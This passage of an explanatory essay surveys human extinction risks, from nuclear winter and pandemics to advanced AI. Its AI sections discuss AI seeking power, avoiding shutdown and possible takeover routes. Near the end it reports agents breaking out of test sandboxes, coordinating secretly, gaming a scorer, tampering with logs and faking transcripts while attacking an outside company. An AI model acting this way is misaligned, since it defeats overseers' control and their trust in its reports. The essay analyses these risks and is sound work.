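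Neither side has good data on those cities. The Rutgers side took figures for burnable material in rich countries, scaled them by population density and halved them. The Los Alamos side looked at Google Earth images and saw mostly concrete. Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months, so there is some evidence that smoke can rise high enough. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war that Xia's team modelled.

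Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that the disagreement has divided university scientists from the weapons laboratories since the 1980s. The laboratories have an interest in the answer, because the case for building first-strike weapons is weaker if a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it. Many of the university scientists have an interest too, because they want disarmament. The split is not perfect, though. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020), a team from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, combined a model of individual fire plumes with a global climate model. Robock and colleagues count the results among those that support their own.

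The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee ran no models of its own and largely avoided judging which team was more believable. It divided the problem into steps, from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society, and found that every step adds uncertainty. The least certain steps were the fires and their emissions, and what people would do about food. The committee thought it more plausible that countries would use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the scenario that produced the estimate of 5 billion deaths. Fallout was outside the committee's remit.

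In 2026 researchers at the University of Exeter used a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on the Ukraine-Russia border. *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports that in the simulation the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, Russia cooled by about 5°C, and the effects lasted about six years. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

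This dispute matters a great deal for how many people would starve, but less for whether everyone would die. If Los Alamos is right, a regional nuclear war would leave the world's harvests largely intact. If Rutgers is right, the outcomes would be those in the table above, where some people survive even in the scenario in the bottom row.

### Who would be left after a nuclear winter

In that bottom row, 1.4 billion people still have food at the end of the second year. The count stops before the worst harvests, but even a tenth of today's crops would feed several hundred million people if they ate the grain instead of giving it to animals.

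Most of the cities that would burn are in the Northern Hemisphere, so the south would get less soot, and the oceans would keep coasts and islands milder than inland areas. In Xia's model, Australia could still feed itself after the largest war, and New Zealand suffered less than most countries. The Australian result depends heavily on wheat, which makes up almost half of the country's diet once trade stops, and the model treats all wheat as spring-sown.

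New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson applied published crop models to 38 island nations. According to the University of Otago (2023), where Wilson works, they found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could probably feed their people even in an extreme nuclear winter. They were less confident that those countries could keep an industrial society going. New Zealand, for example, imports its refined fuel and can't make many of the spare parts for its farm machinery.

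Crop models of nuclear winter have seldom been tested with physical experiments. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (2026), Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew staple crops in chambers that imitated the light and cold. Wheat, canola and potatoes gave usable harvests under the conditions expected in the tropics. Under temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the models used to estimate famine do not account for. The models may therefore overestimate harvests in some regions, but the experiment also supports the idea that farming would survive somewhere.

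Hardly any climate modellers have estimated the probability of human extinction. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 simulation of the 150-million-tonne case, put the chance that it would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Oman expected survivors to live by fishing and less productive farming, mainly in places like New Zealand, and assumed that 1,000 to 5,000 people would be enough for the species to survive. Two colleagues who were asked the same question answered "very close to 0" and "very low probability".

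Oman had never made such an estimate before, and based it mostly on a comparison with the Toba eruption, which humans survived. If Toba cooled the planet less than Oman assumed, as some later work suggests, then surviving it is weaker evidence that humans would survive the war. Oman also allowed a 1 to 5% chance that conditions in the Southern Hemisphere would be materially worse than the comparison implied. If that chance is 5%, and one such case in a hundred would lead to extinction, the overall risk, given that the war happens, is 1 in 2,000. That is still small, but it is at least five times Oman's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the comparison is wrong.

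In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) write that severe ecological damage from nuclear war could cause human extinction, but they give no probability. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an online essay, puts the chance below 1% even in a full-scale war. One reader agreed about the weapons that exist today, but pointed out that larger arsenals would increase the danger, and that the world had over 70,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War and could now afford far more. Oman thought that each additional weapon would matter less, because the number of cities that could burn is limited, and worried more about a war that put soot over the Southern Hemisphere.

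### Climate change

Climate change kills through heat, drought, floods, hunger and disease, but it does so over decades, which gives people time to move and adapt. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. The RAND assessment, which Congress asked to cover the next 30 years, treats 2°C of warming as likely and catastrophic for some regions, though not for the world as a whole. It puts the chance of exceeding 4°C in that period at less than 1%. The chance must be higher over a longer period, since the planet keeps warming as long as people keep adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

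Fears of something much worse rest mainly on two possibilities. The first is that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is higher than most scientists think. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three. That leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value is above or below the range. The second possibility is that thawing permafrost releases methane, which would add to the warming.

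The climate could also change abruptly at some threshold. Banks of low cloud over the subtropical oceans reflect a lot of sunlight. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these clouds broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, which added 8°C of warming. That level is a little over two doublings above the pre-industrial 280 parts per million, so with a sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, the world would already have warmed by more than 6°C before the clouds broke up, and the total would be nearly 15°C. But the air now contains about 430 parts per million, and at the recent increase of around 3 a year, reaching 1,300 would take almost three centuries. Schneider's team also stressed how uncertain the result was.

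In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that the worst cases of climate change were "dangerously underexplored". They said nobody had done the work to rule out human extinction, though they did not claim it was likely. They also argued that direct effects such as heat might not be the main danger. Failed harvests and mass migration, for example, could start wars or bring down weak governments.

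Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both looked for ways warming could directly kill everyone, and both concluded that the risk is very low. A large part of the reason is that some cold places could warm a lot and still be bearable. Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, has an average temperature of about 6°C. If it warmed by 15°C, it would be roughly as warm as New Orleans is now. The average doesn't reflect heatwaves, and a warm place still needs soil and rain, so this shows only that some land would remain bearable. Warming would have to make every such place unlivable to cause extinction, and no published model projects anything close to that within the next few decades.

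Kemp could still be right that the research is neglected. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change covers existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and there is very little evidence about how much warming would make a modern society collapse.

### Natural disease and engineered pathogens

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The worst known case for a whole region is the Americas after 1492, where by one estimate epidemics brought from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous people. Millions survived, even though the epidemics involved many diseases to which they had no previous exposure.

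To cause human extinction, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Natural selection does not favour such diseases, because a germ that kills its hosts before they can infect others tends to die out. In a population of billions, some people will also usually have exceptional resistance. People keep away from the sick, and several Pacific island nations kept COVID-19 out until 2022. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known animal and plant extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

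Engineered pathogens worry researchers more because these limits might not apply to them. Someone who altered a germ could give it combinations of traits that evolution would not favour, and could release it in many places at once. Several governments have run large biological weapons programmes, despite a treaty that now bans them. As the tools get cheaper, smaller groups may be able to do what once only states could do. Few groups would want to kill everyone, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which held near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make an anthrax weapon and killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s.

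In 2017 the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of a biological weapon or engineered germ wiping out humanity to be "extremely low", though they did not rule it out and thought it worth spending money to prevent. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is over 300 times his estimate for natural pandemics. His estimate is higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's partly because it again covers existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's number is still much too high.

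Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Much of the disagreement about extinction is over how many people would be both able and willing to cause it. Someone who thinks hardly anyone capable of such an attack would want to kill the whole species, including themselves and their families, will put the probability of extinction very low. Someone who expects millions of people to have the capability by 2050 may not be reassured, because a single attacker would be enough.

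A pandemic might also fail to reach everybody. Researchers who study more plausible attacks tend to describe the collapse of society rather than the death of every person. A fast and lethal outbreak might kill or frighten away the workers who keep food, water and electricity flowing, or an infection might spread widely before anyone noticed it. In either case, a country that closed its borders early could escape. Boyd and Wilson have also proposed using islands as refuges from extreme pandemics, which an attacker who wanted no survivors would have to plan for. The University of Otago notes that New Zealand and Australia are among the countries most likely to survive an extreme pandemic.

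### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of leading biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which might leave no such refuges. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the group thought that doing so was at least a decade away, but some of its members had been working towards it.

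The group was concerned that immune systems, which recognise germs largely by their shape, might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The microbes and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. An ordinary pandemic fades when the chain of infected people breaks, but a mirror bacterium might persist in the environment, and it could destroy crops as well as kill people. The group described the possible harm as being "of unprecedented scope and scale" and called for a halt to research aimed at creating such organisms.

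This is still a prediction, because mirror bacteria do not exist. They might struggle to find enough food in a world of ordinary molecules, or some immune defences might work better against them than the group expects. Testing the most important claims directly would mean making the organism, which the group wants to prevent.

Scientists quickly took up the warning, meeting to discuss it at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, though this does not bind governments. It is harder to agree on where research should stop, because individual mirror-image molecules are harmless in themselves and may make useful medicines, but the skills used to make them could bring a whole mirror cell closer.

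The episode gives reasons for both more and less concern about extinction. Ord's table includes a row for unforeseen man-made risks, and very few people would have named this one in 2020. But biologists noticed the danger long before anyone could create it, and some of those who stood to gain most from the research asked for it to stop.

### When one disaster leads to another

Disasters can also make each other worse, as seems to have happened in some of the great extinctions in the fossil record. At the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, volcanic activity warmed the planet, and the oceans then turned acidic and lost oxygen. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs may have struck a world that vast eruptions had already damaged.

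Modern societies could fail in a similar sequence. A war might cut off fuel, stopping tractors and lorries, and cities would run out of food within days or weeks even if there was grain in the fields. Hungry and crowded people would catch more diseases, and laboratories that might have made a vaccine would have no power. The National Academies committee thought that links between supply chains, banks and communications could spread the shock of a nuclear attack well beyond the countries involved, but that the same links could help countries recover.

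In 2013, Seth Baum and two colleagues described how a war or pandemic could lead to sudden warming. If countries were holding temperatures down by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the war or pandemic could stop the spraying. The particles would fall out within a few years, and decades of postponed warming would arrive almost at once, when people were least able to cope with it.

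Researchers have no good way to estimate the probability of such chains, because each link depends on the one before and on what people do in between. A story with many steps can feel convincing even though each step makes the whole less likely, so people can easily overestimate the probability. Studying each hazard alone, as most of the models above do, can easily lead to underestimates.

Combinations of catastrophes are most dangerous when each one removes different refuges. Nuclear winter and pandemics would mostly spare the same ones, because remote southern islands are well placed to survive both. But these islands all depend on imports. A country that had used up its spare parts during a pandemic would be less able to farm through a nuclear winter ten years later.

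### From billions of deaths to extinction

The world has about 8.3 billion people. A catastrophe that killed 90% of them would be far worse than anything in history, but it would leave 830 million, about as many people as were alive in the middle of the 18th century. Six such catastrophes in a row, each killing 90% of the survivors, would leave 8,300 people, still above the forecasters' threshold of 5,000. A single event would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to bring the population below that threshold.

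Such calculations are too optimistic if the survivors are scattered in groups that are each too small to sustain themselves. A few thousand people might survive in the long run if they lived together on one island, but probably not if they were spread across a thousand separate valleys.

Most of the causes of death in these models weaken as people die. In a famine, each death leaves more food for those who remain. An infection spreads more slowly when there are fewer people and they live further apart, and a war ends when nobody is left to give orders or launch missiles. This is the main reason researchers who expect a nuclear war to kill billions can also believe that it would almost certainly leave survivors.

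A mirror bacterium might not weaken in that way, and neither would an intelligent enemy that searched for the last survivors. RAND researchers have since asked whether an AI could use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill those survivors.

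## The argument that advanced AI could end humanity

AI is a more plausible cause of human extinction than nuclear war if a system able to hunt down the last survivors could exist and would have some reason to do it. The case for thinking so has six premises:

1. AI far more capable than people is possible, and may come within decades.
2. Developers have strong reasons to build it.
3. Its goals may not be the ones its developers intended.
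4. Most goals would give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. It could overpower humanity.
6. Everyone would then die, either because the AI killed them deliberately or as a side effect of something else it did.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked through a very similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's premises end with humans permanently losing power and leave open whether anyone dies.

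### Whether anyone could build it, and would

Human intelligence is probably far below the physical limit. Brains have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and their neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles in that time. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that systems without these constraints could learn, plan and reason much better than people. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, adds that evolution could not easily make human brains larger, because bigger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder. Developers who want a larger AI can often just connect more chips, so progress is unlikely to stop for long at the level of the best human scientists.

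How soon AI might become capable of ending humanity depends partly on how much it speeds up its own development. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and many later writers call it the singularity.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who thinks Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is much too high, is also sceptical of this argument. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that improvements usually get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at any stage that AI cannot speed up, such as building a factory, and large increases in computing power often bring much smaller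 gains in performance.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but the argument does not require one. Carlsmith puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than earlier writers did. Slower progress would help mainly by giving people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

The reasons to build such systems are largely commercial. An AI that can make plans and carry them out is worth more than one that only answers questions, and a company that holds back may lose its customers to one that doesn't. More than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but the race went on, as El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) recount in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*

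Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. People have also held back from using technologies before. They have not cloned human beings, and after several accidents the United States built far fewer nuclear reactors than it might have. But human cloning was easier to give up because hardly anyone was making money from it.

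### Goals nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous network of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well on some measure. They do not write its goals line by line, and they cannot simply read its goals off the numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good scores. The system might have the goal its developers intended, or it might aim at high scores for their own sake. It might also have some unrelated long-term goal, and behave well in testing because that is the surest way to be released.

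Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with the hope of some philosophers in the tradition of Kant that a more rational being would also be more moral. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make the program better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, however well it understood that people normally play to win.

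The example also counters an objection from the investor Marc Andreessen, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out premise by premise. Andreessen finds it contradictory to imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. There is no contradiction if the AI understands exactly what people wanted but has a different goal. He also calls such fears unfalsifiable. That is a fair criticism of undated predictions, but Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that many readers would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

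A more serious objection is that developers will notice the problem and fix it. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release, and thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Companies also have strong reasons to avoid selling a product that could act against its customers or expose the company to lawsuits.

Testing works less well if a system can tell it is being tested. Safety measures may also make a system slower or more expensive, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, graded seven AI companies on their preparations for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. According to Grey and Segerie, Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and five of the seven got an F.

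### Why an AI might seek power

Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise a shipping line's profits over the next ten years. The system cannot do that if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. More money, more computing power and some influence over port authorities would all help. Little of this is specific to shipping, and the same things would help a system trying to cure a disease or win a war. Researchers call them instrumental goals because they are useful for nearly any end, so an AI could pursue them without fearing death or loving power.

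In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, avoiding shutdown is the better choice for a system under most of the goals it could have. Suppose, for example, that shutdown leads to one outcome, while continuing to run leaves three others open. If the system is equally likely to prefer any of the four, avoiding shutdown is better in three cases out of four. If continuing to run left a thousand outcomes open, avoiding shutdown would almost always be better.

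Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not show that real AI systems would disempower humanity. One gap, visible even in the toy case, is that developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing, reward it for being helpful and can penalise signs of resistance to shutdown. Some goals, such as booking a flight within an hour, are also too small to make seeking power worthwhile.

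Defenders can accept all of this, because their argument requires only that some powerful systems seek power. Many of the most valuable jobs for AI, such as running a company or directing research, are also long and open-ended. Carlsmith compares the resulting accident to radioactive fallout, which is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would also try to spread and to defeat the people containing it.

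### Whether it could overpower humanity

Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of intelligence, not strength, and many writers fear that a more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans in the same way. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. Humans will also have a good deal of control over how they make AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved.

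An AI that sought power would have some large advantages. It could copy itself, and the copies might work together better than any human group. It could earn or steal money, hire people, break into computers, and take over fully automated factories and weapons.

Each of these routes has obstacles. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and a large laboratory is hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual may not outperform a government with its own AI systems. Carlsmith therefore expects some attempts to fail, perhaps after doing serious damage, and expects people to respond with recalls, new laws and possibly worldwide bans.

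That response could come too late if AI capabilities grew very quickly, or if the systems behaved well until they were in a position to win. If nearly all the most capable systems had goals that conflicted with ours, and they also drove most of the world's economic growth, people could lose control without any one AI taking over. Humans dominate chimpanzees in a similar way, although no individual human rules the world.

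### From loss of control to extinction

Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could lose control gradually, by delegating more and more decisions, without any disaster. In their view, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody anywhere could adapt or recover.

One explanation is that the AI would see people as an obstacle, because they might try to switch it off, compete with it for resources or build a rival. Another is that it would be indifferent to them. Humans have wiped out many species just by clearing the land they lived on, and an AI could do the same to us by covering the continents with power stations and data centres or altering the atmosphere for its own purposes.

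Some researchers think that an AI firmly in control would have little reason to kill everyone. People who had already lost control would be no threat, and sparing them would take few resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could build in space could leave the planet alone and still use almost all of that light. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human preferences, has argued that even a very slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them. An AI might pick up that much concern from human writing. It might also keep people alive to study them or to bargain with other AI systems that cared about them.

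Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, replies that an AI with no concern for people at all would have no reason to give up even a little for their sake.

An AI would have more reason to kill people while it is still fighting for control, when people are a real threat and everything it needs is on Earth. Both reasons weaken once it has won. Carlsmith also notes that an AI could get much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services, and that training might remove its willingness to harm people directly even if it still sought power in other ways. So one can consistently expect humanity to lose control of AI while thinking extinction much less likely. There is no direct evidence on whether losing control would lead to extinction, and this seems the least certain step in the argument.

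### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. The relevant systems make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. The last two columns below, which are not Carlsmith's, show the results if every probability is 15 percentage points lower or higher, with the final premise capped at 99%.

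| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 25% | 55% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 50% | 80% |
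| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 80% | 99% |
| **Product** | | **5.1%** | **0.8%** | **18%** |

Each change in the table is modest, and many people who broadly agree about AI could differ by 15 points on any one of these questions. But multiplying each set of probabilities together gives results that differ by a factor of more than 20. Someone who cut each of Carlsmith's probabilities by about a third would get half of one per cent, a tenth of the original answer. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave about 1% and 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

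The calculation also gives a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI by 2070. To get a probability of extinction, we multiply that by the chance that everyone then dies. The result is about 4.9% if that chance is 90%, and 0.5% if it is 10%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%, without revising the separate steps. When moving to the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure has no end date, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

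### Whether splitting the argument into steps distorts the answer

Many forecasters distrust the argument because it needs many steps to all be true, the same problem that critics of long arguments see in chains of disasters. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt, writing that the whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

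Yudkowsky thinks the greater danger is that splitting an argument into steps makes its conclusion look too unlikely, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%, so anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. People also find it hard to judge a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the technical problem would clearly be unsolved and earlier warnings would clearly not have been enough, so the probability of something much worse should be higher. The conclusion might also be true even if one of the steps is false, for instance because someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity and not for profit. Carlsmith agreed with this last point and would have added a percentage point or two to his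 estimate for it.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of the report, objected that an estimate of 5% means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's calculation treats catastrophe as something that happens only if a series of things go wrong. Lifland would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had made a similar objection. Suppose that safety requires researchers to solve the technical problem, every leading developer to use the solution, nobody to steal a dangerous model, and governments to stop reckless latecomers. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all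 four is 41%, and the risk is 59%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is as valid as Carlsmith's.

In the online discussion, Carlsmith defends the method on the grounds that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to be true. He repeats the calculation in the report's appendix with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the first answer and deliberately kept the versions consistent. Splitting up the argument still helps show where two people disagree, but it is much less reliable for producing a number, because the result depends heavily on whether someone has listed the requirements for disaster or for safety.

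### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every person on Earth will die. They do not think building one is inevitable, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers train AI systems without understanding the result. They expect a system's goals to only loosely resemble what the training rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they think the outcome is predictable, just as a beginner can safely predict losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

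They also think there would be no second chance. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but safety methods would get their first real test on the first AI that was able to take over, and if the methods failed, nobody would be left to improve them.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane call this speculative. They object that no existing system could improve itself autonomously, and that a system is not conscious or scheming just because nobody understands its inner workings. The second point is right, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only the weaker claim that developers cannot check a system's goals. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a more political objection, describing talk of extinction as mainly a distraction from the growing power of technology companies, inflated by an investment bubble. That might explain why the idea gets so much attention, but it has little bearing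 on whether the idea is true.

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether people can learn enough from weaker systems. Carlsmith expects many warnings and at least some useful corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's behaviour when it has no chance of winning is a poor guide to its behaviour when it does. They may be right, but that alone does not justify near certainty. Their example of sweeteners shows that training can miss its target, but not that it almost always misses by a fatal margin. Even with sweeteners available, most people still eat plenty of food that contains calories.

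### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate and superior species. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

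Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving indefinitely, but they disagree about what follows. In their view, safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always gained power through their tools. They therefore compare AI with people who have AI to help them. They think the AI would be far ahead in very few important tasks, because human performance is often already close to the best that anyone could achieve in an unpredictable world. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

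Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a very capable AI will gain power, and try to make sure that it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop it from gaining that much power. They propose measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. They also expect market forces to help. Of four companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and did best commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They leave out military AI, a large exception in an argument about human extinction.

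The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes nearly every part of this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control would be enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by another writer, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

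Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but a much weaker reason to expect safety. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They were discussing human attackers, but an AI that had escaped its developers' control would not have to wait either.

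Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks both sides pay too much attention to AI that escapes control. Many people find that scenario implausible and so dismiss the whole danger, but an obedient superintelligence could still make it much easier for someone to create a threat such as an engineered pathogen. Kapoor and Narayanan also take misuse seriously. They would respond mainly by strengthening society's defences, because nothing in AI is as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon.

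### What the progress of 2026 has changed

The first two premises are much stronger than they were when Carlsmith wrote. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* Companies now compete to sell systems that plan and act on their own. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google in May for not publishing the code or full instructions behind its claim that agents had built an operating system for $916. But they accepted that the claim added to "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help.

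AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. This is evidence against the view that AI could not contribute to its own improvement. However, it falls far short of an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's doubts about whether such growth can last still apply.

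The evidence on persuasion bears on whether an AI could overpower people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It is not quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because they had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity voluntarily.

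Raising Carlsmith's first two probabilities to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged increases the product from 5.1% to 9.9%. Greater capability therefore cannot double the estimate unless it also affects the later steps. It probably does, because Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems assumed that researchers might have fifty years to work on the problem.

Better mathematics does little to answer whether AI systems acquire unintended goals and seek power, because that is a question about how they behave. No result from 2026 shows whether an AI that had taken control would kill everyone or leave them alone.

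## What AI systems have done, and whether an AI could kill everyone

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on another company's computers. The attack, along with experiments and measurements from the same year, is evidence about the earlier premises of the argument, which concern how capable AI systems are, whether they have goals their developers never intended, and what they will do to achieve those goals. Researchers at RAND have tried to answer a separate question, whether a capable and hostile AI could kill everyone, by working out how that might happen.

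### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, running each agent in its own sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from everything else. The agents still found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

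Along the way, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages on the message board. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, so the investigators could not assume the agents' own records were accurate. At least one agent identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

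This is close to a textbook case of an instrumental goal. The task did not include attacking an outside company, but information about the scorer would have helped an agent score well on almost any version of the task. The incident also counts against relying on restricting and monitoring AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though they could fairly answer that OpenAI had built its restrictions badly.

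The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek lasting power. A good score on a test is a small goal, and an agent that has achieved it has nothing further to do. OpenAI was also testing the agents on hacking, so it was already asking them to use their skill at breaking into computers. Cheating on a test is much less extreme than fighting to avoid shutdown, which is itself less extreme than trying to kill people.

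### Models that try to please the grader

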